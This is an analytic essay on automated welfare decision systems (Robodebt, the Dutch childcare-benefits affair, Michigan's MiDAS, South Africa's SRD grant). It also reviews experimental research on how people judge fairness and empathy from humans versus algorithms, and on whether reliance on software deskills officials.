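Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The welfare department compared these reports with the tax office's figures from employers to find people who had under-reported. A mismatch alone proves little, so a compliance officer used to look into it. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the later inquiry, officers manually checked about 20,000 files a year.

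Robodebt largely replaced officers' enquiries with a formula called income averaging. The department took a person's total earnings for the year from tax data and spread them evenly over the year's fortnights (Information Age, *Crude and cruel*).

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns nothing in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and collects $500 each time. She then finishes her course, leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure she should have received only $50 a fortnight (500 − 0.5 × 900), so the formula produces a debt of $450 × 13, or $5,850.

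A cheat who secretly earned $2,000 every fortnight while on the benefit, and nothing afterwards, would have the same annual income as the student. The formula would give both of them a debt of $5,850, although the cheat owes $6,500. Anyone who saw their payslips could tell the two cases apart.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to find their own payslips. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone contacted in 2016 might need proof from an employer that had since closed. If they sent nothing, the department could treat their averaged income as what they had earned. Averaging suits people with steady wages. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who advised the inquiry, points out that many recipients were students or worked irregular hours.

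The Australian government raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, the report in which a Senate committee called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commissioner heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

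Some people noticed the fault, so the human judgement that critics of automation value was present in the system, but it could correct only one case at a time. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who reviewed individual debts, repeatedly rejected averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Commission that she had warned senior managers, without result. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, that the department pass important ones to senior officials, and that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff.

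### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents enter on a form, and settles the correct amount later. Parents had to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. If they could not, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the state advances €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid €1,800 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the tax office would treat €11,800 of the costs as paid and reclaim about €167, but it applied an all-or-nothing rule and would demand the full €10,000. The statute did not clearly require this. The tax office read it that way, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

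From 2013, the office also used a risk-classification model, trained on past applications, to score new ones. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's privacy regulator later found this use of the data unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why a family had scored highly.

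The model replaced the official's judgement about whom to suspect, and the official didn't have the reasons he needed to question its selections. People carried out most of the remaining steps. They asked parents for documents, often without saying which ones were missing, and reclaimed the money. The office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

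Parliament held two inquiries. The first concluded in 2020 that the running of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law, as the Dutch cabinet acknowledged. It criticised rules and practices that failed to take proper account of individual circumstances. The Dutch call taking account of them the "human measure" (*menselijke maat*). The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening (2024), blamed all three branches of the state for losing sight of people and the law in a hardened political climate.

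Warnings went unheeded here too. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, advised compensating one group of parents, but her managers did not follow the advice. On receiving the second report, the speaker of the lower house of parliament said that there had been signals and nobody had acted on them (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Both the tax office's staff and the court that reviewed its decisions failed to apply the human measure.

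### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. When a claim did not match its records, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not reply, the program could treat that as grounds for finding fraud. Fraud normally requires a deliberate falsehood, so somebody has to judge whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. For nearly two years, the agency used the program to make many of these judgements without staff involvement.

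Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in this period. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state then re-examined 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of them, about 21,000, were false accusations.

The agency also reviewed cases that the computer had identified but that staff had helped to decide. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. If the two sets of cases were alike, involving staff roughly halved the share of false accusations. None of the other three examples allows such a direct comparison between software and people.

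However, the cases staff handled may well have differed from those the program decided alone. If a case was more likely to reach staff once the claimant had replied, for example, the staff had better information as well as better judgement. Their error rate of almost half was also still very high. Automation bias could explain part of that rate, but in 72% of these reversals the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. Staff who worked from those averages could make the same mistake as the program.

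The completed review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them. An agency that judged its accuracy by successful appeals would have missed all of these reversed cases.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

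South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 as pandemic relief for unemployed adults, and it now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with little or no income. It was digital from early on, so few applicants ever had a caseworker. The original rules allowed people to apply electronically or in other ways, but regulations in April 2022 made the online form the only way to apply. Applicants for the country's other grants can still get help from staff at South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) offices.

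SASSA runs two automated checks on applicants. It looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also has banks check whether more than R624 came into the applicant's account that month. If the two checks disagree, the bank check overrides the database check.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to pass on to their mother. The automated check of her bank account counts the money as her income, and she loses that month's grant. A clerk could have asked what the money was for. The regulations also barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the government conceded in court that this made the appeal process too narrow.

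The databases also caused errors. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that in the first weeks of the grant, 2.1 million applications failed because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance records, and that SASSA later said up to 85% of these rejections (nearly 1.8 million) may have been wrong. According to Roberts (2026), the two organisations that took the government to court over the grant, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, put the error rate of the database checks at 33% and say that 99% of appeals fail. These figures come from only one side of the case, and a high rejection rate would not prove that the appeals had merit, though it is consistent with a rule against new evidence.

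In January 2025, High Court judge Leonard Twala ruled mostly for the two organisations in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud. But he held that the state must also take applications at its offices, that only regular payments count as income, and that appeals must allow new evidence. He also ruled that the database and bank checks were unconstitutional, and described the bank check as "fully automated" and unfair.

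Twala also objected that the regulations gave officials "unfettered discretion" over conflicts between the two checks. He wanted claimants to have access to staff, but he also wanted rules governing what staff could decide, so his judgment only partly supports giving officials more freedom.

The ruling has not yet changed anything for applicants because the government's appeal suspended it (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the department and SASSA argued that replacing the automated process with human intervention for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office. The court reserved judgment, and allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*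 later reported that the government was waiting for the appeal court's decision before finalising a permanent income-support policy. About 8 million people were then receiving the grant.

The warning about paralysis would be plausible if officials had to do all the checks themselves. At five minutes a person, checking 15 million people every month would take 1.25 million hours, the full working time of more than 8,000 officials. But the two organisations' lawyer told the court that they wanted an additional route for the minority who could not apply online, which would require far fewer officials.

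### Software, law and political aims

Imagining clerks applying the same rule by hand in each case helps show how much of the harm came from the software.

An Australian clerk who averaged the student's earnings would also have charged her $5,850. The scheme began with a "manual" version, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. Automation mattered mainly because of its scale. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and some of them might have refused or complained. The law already ruled out the method, so it was not the cause. The political aim was to save money, and the department proposed the scheme as a budget measure. According to a summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the Commission presented evidence that welfare fraud was tiny and criticised ministers who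 had given the opposite impression.

In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from a harsh rule under which clerks could and did reclaim a full year's benefit over a small shortfall. The model influenced which families they investigated, so it contributed to the discrimination but had little effect on the size of the debts. Politicians had demanded a stricter approach after a 2013 scandal over benefits paid to people brought from Bulgaria to claim them. The broadcaster EO reports that the second inquiry held parliament jointly responsible because it had passed bad laws.

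Software is most clearly at fault in Michigan. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing data, so that the system often accused people on incomplete information. But state law set the penalties, which were up to 400% of the money claimed. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had also restricted eligibility two years before it introduced the system, and that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits later fell from 40% to 27%. Steve Gray, who helped to expose the false accusations before a new governor put him in charge of the state's unemployment agency, said the low figure "was baked into the system". He may be right that it was intended, but because the law had also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the software.

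The budget matters most in the South African case. The department introduced the bank check to keep spending within R44 billion, which was enough for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million then qualified. A clerk who had to count every deposit as income would also have refused the woman with R700. Twala concluded that the state intended the barriers to reduce the number of recipients. The Treasury denies any improper purpose and says that the checks remove people who do not qualify, so the appeal judges may disagree with Twala. The two organisations argue that if the government wants to pay fewer people, it should openly change who is eligible.

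In all four countries, software made it easy to apply a harsh policy to a great many people. Without it, a shortage of officials might have slowed the policy down. But a shortage of staff slows good policies as much as bad ones, and South Africa could hardly pay 8 million people a month without automation. A better safeguard would let the people who see individual cases change the rule. The Australian tribunal members could cancel a debt but could not change the formula, and the managers who controlled the formula rarely met the people it affected. The Commission recommended that senior executives spend some time serving the public.

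### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at finding out how harm happened. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, an agency treated missing proof or silence as a reason to demand money, and people who were ill, disorganised or no longer at the same address were less able to respond. Ranchordás describes the same mechanism, in which ordinary mistakes cost people their rights. An agency designing a new system can check for this mechanism, whether or not similar systems have caused harm elsewhere.

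Inquiries also find harm that nobody was counting. Michigan's agency had no reason to list people who had accepted a false accusation without contesting it until outsiders demanded a review. Records of refusals omit the South Africans who never applied because they had no phone.

Rates are much harder to establish. The 93% in Michigan is a share of the fraud findings that the state reviewed, not of all decisions. If the system had handled a million claims in the same period (a hypothetical figure), the 21,000 false accusations would amount to about 2% of them. That would still be a scandal. Neither percentage shows how much real fraud the system missed.

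It is even harder to know what officials would have done instead. Australia's compliance officers handled 20,000 files a year, but no figure shows how often they wrongly raised a debt. They certainly harmed fewer people than Robodebt did, partly because they checked fewer people. The Michigan figures of 93% and 47.5% come closest to an answer, but staff there started from the computer's accusations, so the figures do not show how officials would have performed without the system.

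Inquiries and court cases can also make automated systems look more harmful than human officials, because automated failures are easier to discover. Software makes the same mistake thousands of times, so its victims share a complaint and their lawyers can challenge a single method. There is no such pattern when a thousand officials each misjudge a few claims for different reasons. Suppose 100 automated offices and 100 human ones serve similar people, and five of each do serious harm. If investigators discover four of the automated failures but only one of the human ones, scandals will seem four times as common under automation, although both kinds of office do serious harm equally often.

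Injustice by human officials does sometimes lead to an inquiry. In Britain's Windrush scandal, immigration officials demanded extensive documentary proof from people who had lived in the country lawfully for decades, and wrongly detained or deported some of them. Wendy Williams's *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020) followed. But as with an automated system, one policy was applied to many people, which made the harm visible. A single caseworker who disbelieves claimants with a certain accent may never attract a lawyer's attention.

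Inquiries and court cases also leave out the successes of automated systems. Estonia's automatic offers of family benefits have presumably saved many parents from filling in a form or missing a deadline, but a parliament is unlikely to set up an inquiry to count them.

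## How people respond to decisions and empathy from humans and machines

Inquiries can show how much money people lost, but not whether they would have reacted better to the same decision if a person had made it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react to official decisions, and in recent years they have run similar experiments in which machines make the decisions.

### Feeling heard

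Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, as opposed to its result. The American psychologists Tom Tyler and E. Allan Lind did much of the research showing that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair. People tend to consider a procedure fair when they can tell their side of the story, feel heard, are treated with respect and are given sincere reasons. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and those who regarded them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law.

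Being heard could matter because people hope to influence the result, or because a chance to speak shows them that they count. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested these two explanations in an experiment about setting work targets. Some participants could comment before the experimenter set their target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented before the target was set rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who commented too late to change it, and then those who could not comment. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A machine that uses what people tell it could let them influence the result, but it is less clear that it could make them feel that they count.

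However, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research in which speaking up with little chance of changing the outcome made people think the procedure was less fair. Coglianese's sympathetic official might therefore annoy claimants if he had no power to reopen their cases.

### Human and algorithmic judges

Researchers usually measure procedural justice with rating scales after a real or imagined encounter. Chen and colleagues had 1,710 American adults read about an imaginary man called John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe. They introduced both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.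 In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. Human decision-makers scored about 0.5 points higher than algorithms. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added 0.3 points. The gap between humans and algorithms was not detectably larger for a prison sentence than for a camera, which is surprising if people share Tasioulas's view that sentencing is special. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and other experiments suggest that the type of case matters. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted algorithmic judges least in cases with emotional complications.

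Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of almost 0.6 points in perceived fairness between the human and the algorithm. On average, participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing at about 4.3, a human who held none at 4.6, and a human who held one at 4.9. When the algorithm held a hearing and its reasoning was understandable, participants thought it about as fair as a human who held no hearing and whose reasoning was hard to understand.

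The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". It closes the gap only when the machine follows a good procedure and the person follows a poor one. Human judges gained at least as much from a hearing and clear reasoning, so they stayed ahead whenever the procedures were equal. Still, this unequal comparison may be realistic for many public offices. A caseworker with an hour left to get through ninety claimants won't hold hearings, while software could at least ask each claimant what had happened.

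Chen and colleagues also estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. They asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a say. Doubts about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about thoroughness for 27%, doubts about understanding for 12%, and the lack of a say for only 2%. People therefore seem to have objected to algorithmic judges mostly because they expected worse decisions, even though they had just read that the algorithm was very accurate. If so, a good public record of accuracy might remove much of the objection. However, the percentages depend on a strong, untestable assumption that no unmeasured trait, such as general suspicion of computers, affects answers about both accuracy and fairness.

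### Adding a human reviewer

Most governments that worry about public acceptance plan to have an official approve a machine's recommendation, rather than give claimants a hearing before a machine. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement with 7,651 participants, who judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. Overall, participants saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones, but this gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm, even if the human scrutinised its recommendation only minimally. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that participants thought AI judges less fair than human judges but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human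 decisions.

The participants gave almost full credit to an official who barely looked at the case. This is convenient for governments but hard to reconcile with the theory that people want recognition. Susienka's argument requires an official who considers the claimant and takes responsibility for the result. Chen and Hermstrüwer's team warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate. Michigan's staff would probably have reassured the public in this way, despite their high error rate.

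The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers' summary doesn't explain the difference, but people who expect courts to make biased decisions may be slower to believe that a judge will correct a biased algorithm.

### Choosing between permit systems

When people rate one procedure at a time, they can say they want a human without giving up anything for it. In a conjoint experiment, they must choose between two procedures that differ in several features at once, such as accuracy and cost. Researchers set each feature at random, so they can estimate the effect of each one by averaging over the others. If people choose procedures with an appeal 55% of the time and procedures without one 45% of the time, the appeal makes a procedure 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

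*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Each respondent chose between five pairs of systems for issuing work visas and five pairs for issuing parking permits. For half of them, the parking permits depended on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. For the others, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion.

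| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 per application, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

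The figures are percentage-point changes in how often respondents chose a system. Human involvement mattered much less than accuracy or the option to appeal. For visas, respondents chose a system 8 points more often when its accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. Having officials make most of the decision had roughly the same effect as raising accuracy by 5 points. For parking permits, the effects of human involvement were so small that they might be due to chance.

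When permits depended on need (the last column), respondents most liked systems in which officials made only a quarter of the decision, though that preference was weak too. This is the most interesting result, because Aristotle's argument and the argument from care both imply that human judgement is most valuable when a decision depends on someone's needs. Perhaps respondents, like Weber, suspected that officials with a lot of discretion would favour their friends.

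The experiment probably understates how much people mind losing officials altogether, because an administrator processed the application in every system, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. If the public gives nearly full credit to a nominal reviewer, as the later court experiments suggest, respondents may have felt that a person was involved.

### Claimants and everyone else

Horvath and colleagues didn't vary speed, which is one of the main reasons governments give for automating. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people to weigh speed against accuracy. A representative American sample of 987 people imagined a benefit decision that took officials eight weeks. AI would take one to six weeks less but wrongly refuse 5% to 30% more people. Participants marked their preference on a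 scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, each week saved offset an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals. In a British study of 1,462 people, which used Universal Credit and a four-week wait, each week saved offset about 5 points.

The British study also included a case in which the AI was just as fast and accurate as officials, much like the philosophers' imaginary machine that decides as well as a good official. Participants still slightly preferred officials, with an average score of 45.4, where 50 would mean no preference. This may not be a preference for humans as such, because some participants may have doubted that the AI would perform as promised.

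In both countries, people who claim benefits were less willing than those who don't to let AI decide, scoring nearly 6 points lower on the scale. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having once claimed another benefit didn't noticeably improve their guesses. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so an ordinary opinion poll mostly reflects the views of people the system doesn't assess.

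The third study might help explain the difference. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan had 800 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between pairs of AI programs that varied in speed and accuracy. Both groups cared strongly about accuracy, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Perhaps they know better how hard it is to undo a wrongful refusal.

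In Horvath's experiment, removing the appeal put many people off, but in Dong's study, British participants who were told about a way to seek redress were no more willing to accept AI than those who weren't. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that people assume they can appeal unless told otherwise. If so, an agency would gain little approval by advertising an appeal but could lose a lot by abolishing it.

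### Sympathetic replies from machines

An agency could also automate the listening and expressing of concern that Coglianese wants to keep for people. In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, König and Weissmueller describe the choice as a trade-off between a lighter workload and "inauthentic" engagement with citizens. Claimants might not notice the inauthenticity, because language models write sympathetic replies well. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports experiments with 556 participants, who rated AI replies to people's troubles as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which replies came from AI.

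Those raters read replies written to other people. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) studied people who received a reply themselves, and varied both whether a human or an AI wrote it and which of the two the recipient was told had written it. The AI's replies generally came across as more supportive and responsive than the human ones. But people felt less heard and understood by the same replies when they believed an AI had written them. When people were told the true source, they felt equally heard by humans and AI.

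An AI's reply can tie with a human's because it is better written but loses points when people know an AI wrote it. In an invented example, people give a human's reply 5 out of 7 when they know a human wrote it. The AI's better-written reply scores 5.5 if they think a human wrote it, but 5 if they are told the truth. A hurried caseworker's two-line email would probably do worse than the human replies in such experiments, whose writers had time to work on them.

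To isolate the effect of labelling a reply as human, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave every participant a reply from an AI and told some of them, chosen at random, that a human had written it. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants found the replies labelled as human more empathetic. But the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it.

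Labelling medical advice as human rather than AI seems to have a modest effect on how people rate it. In the first of two studies in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human using AI. Those who saw the human label rated the advice as more empathetic than those who saw the AI label, by 0.27 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen reader from the human-label group would give a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The human label also made the advice seem more reliable, by a similar amount, but not easier to understand.

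Advice from a human using AI did no better than advice from an AI alone, but participants in the court experiments treated a human who consulted an algorithm almost the same as a human who didn't. People may want different things from a judge and from a sympathetic letter, which would explain the difference. A judge who takes advice can still make the decision, while an official who lets software write his condolences may not have thought about the claimant at all.

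People's ratings can also differ from their choices. The 2026 paper's main finding is that people rated AI's empathy more highly than humans' but, given the choice, chose to receive empathy from a human. A benefits agency that relied on satisfaction scores might therefore conclude that claimants would happily give up its telephone staff, when they would still choose to speak to a person.

### Why the label matters

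One explanation of the label effect is prejudice against machines. People also distrusted cash machines and online shopping until they got used to them. Some evidence supports this explanation. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* cites an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or none, to change their attitude to it. In another study, people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. The AI label also lowered people's ratings of the medical advice as much for reliability as for empathy, as one would expect if they were marking it down on every quality. If prejudice is the whole explanation, the effect should shrink as people gain experience of AI.

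People may instead be making a reasonable inference about effort. The psychologist Anat Perry (2023) argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort to give. An official who writes to ask how a claimant is recovering has used time he could have spent on someone else, so the letter is evidence that he thought she was worth that time. A letter from a program isn't evidence of this, because the program can send the same letter to a million people overnight. This inference would explain why people find replies less empathetic when they suspect that AI edited them, and it would remain reasonable even as people became familiar with AI.

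Researchers could separate the effect of effort from prejudice against machines by telling some recipients that an official picked their letter from a menu in two seconds, and others that he spent twenty minutes on it. If recipients care about effort, the two-second letter should do about as badly as one from an AI. If they simply dislike machines, even the two-second letter should do better than the AI's.

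The remaining explanation is that a human gives something a machine can't, such as real understanding of what illness is like, and that people learn from the label whether they have received it. Label experiments cannot confirm this. In Rubin's design, everyone received text from an AI, so nobody received the human understanding that some believed they had, and only their beliefs could have caused the difference in ratings. The result shows that many people think human empathy is worth more, but not whether they are right.

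The explanations also have different implications for an agency that hides the label. If the effect is mere prejudice, a letter written by AI and signed by an official helps the claimant and spares her a needless disappointment. If people care about effort or real understanding, the letter deceives her about what she valued, even if it makes her feel better. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to resting the value of empathy on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. That comparison may support human empathy more than machine empathy, because the parent's concern is real even when the child doubts it. Deception would also be risky in practice, because once claimants suspect that officials' letters come from software, the letters officials write themselves will seem less caring too.

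### Imagined decisions

Nobody in these experiments went to prison or lost a benefit. Chen's participants only read about John Smith for a few minutes. Claimants in Dong's studies knew what it was like to depend on a benefit, and they were less willing to let AI decide than people who had to imagine it, so being affected may well change people's answers. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) uses a more realistic design. Its participants play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each player does better by contributing less, and either a human or an automated system punishes players. The punishment is real but much milder than an eviction.

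Respondents may also have pictured machines that are now out of date. Horvath and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, and the Dong paper's two studies took place in February and September 2022, according to an earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024). All of this was before ChatGPT was released. People who have since asked a chatbot about a rash or a divorce might be more willing to let AI decide, or less willing if it confidently gave them a wrong answer.

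None of these experiments followed participants long enough to see whether they obeyed the decision. Tyler's link between fairness and compliance comes from people's experience of human police and courts. A drop of half a point on a seven-point scale might lead people to ignore an algorithm's rulings or only to complain about them.

Even a strong, lasting preference for humans would not show that the state owes anyone a human decision. Some people would prefer an official of their own race, and no government should satisfy that wish. People's acceptance of a decision is an equally poor guide to whether the state has treated them properly. If a polite hearing makes people more willing to accept a refusal, it will also make them more willing to accept a mistaken one, and they may then not appeal.

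## Whether officials and citizens lose skill and responsibility over time

Experiments that last a few minutes cannot detect changes that take years. After an agency has relied on software for a decade, its officials may have lost skills they no longer practise. Or they may have kept those skills but stopped using them, because agreeing with the software is quicker and safer. More broadly, a state that needs fewer workers and officials may have less reason to treat its citizens well. All of these would be capacity losses, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

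### Moral deskilling

Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The argument of Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, runs roughly like this:

1. Good moral judgement depends on skills, such as noticing that somebody is in trouble or seeing when a rule needs an exception.
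2. People acquire these skills by practising them in situations that call for them.
3. Some technologies take over those situations, so people get less practice.
4. People may then lose the skills or never develop them, and without them they cannot develop practical wisdom or good character.

Vallor compares this with what automation did to factory work in the twentieth century. Machines reduced the value of what machinists and other trained workers knew, but also created new skilled jobs in engineering and offices. She thinks new technologies could also improve moral skills, but doubts that the market is pushing them in that direction.

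Giving routine benefits cases to software and hard ones to officials could make it harder for new caseworkers to learn to recognise the hard ones. Caseworkers learn when a missing reply is unusual by phoning many claimants, most of whom just forgot to return a form. If software deals with everyone who forgot, new caseworkers will have seen few ordinary cases to compare with the exceptions.

The argument that automation erodes officials' skill is weakest where it assumes that practice builds that skill. A caseworker who suspends ninety people an hour without opening their files gets little practice at judging cases. Among the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, years of experience made no clear difference to how well they overrode the algorithm. Gujarat's pollution inspectors were good at choosing which factories to inspect, but they could find out whether they had been right.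 Practice probably improves judgement only where officials learn what happened afterwards. Many offices never tell them, and those offices have less skill to lose.

### Endoscopists with and without software

Much of the recent concern about deskilling comes from a medical study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could measure how well the doctors did without it.

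In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

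However, the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients could have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

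The results on days when the software was on make this more likely. Twenty randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, but doctors using it in the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefits because they compared it with doctors who had already lost skill by using it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would fall without any loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

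Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. That also makes a rapid loss of skill from using the software less plausible, and a lapse of attention more plausible. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected help from software. A lapse of attention harms patients just as much, but an employer can probably correct it faster than it can retrain someone.

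A longer study found no decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better at finding them unaided after working with the software. The others neither improved significantly nor got worse. This study was also observational, and the research team included developers of the software. Still, if lack of practice erodes this skill, the loss should be greater after three years than after three months. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their own study, described it as meant to generate hypotheses, which seems right.

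### From growths to good reasons

Moral judgement, like finding an adenoma, depends partly on noticing. On McDowell's account, a kind person sees which fact matters, and the caseworker in the hospital example has to notice an odd silence before he can act on it. If working with software makes people less watchful, officials could stop noticing such things too.

But the endoscopists could practise their perceptual skill only at work, whereas officials also make moral judgements as parents, friends and neighbours. Automating their job would therefore leave them plenty of practice at being fair or considerate. They would be more likely to lose knowledge specific to the job, such as which illnesses make people miss deadlines and which excuses usually turn out to be true. That loss is narrower than the one Vallor describes, but it could matter just as much to a claimant.

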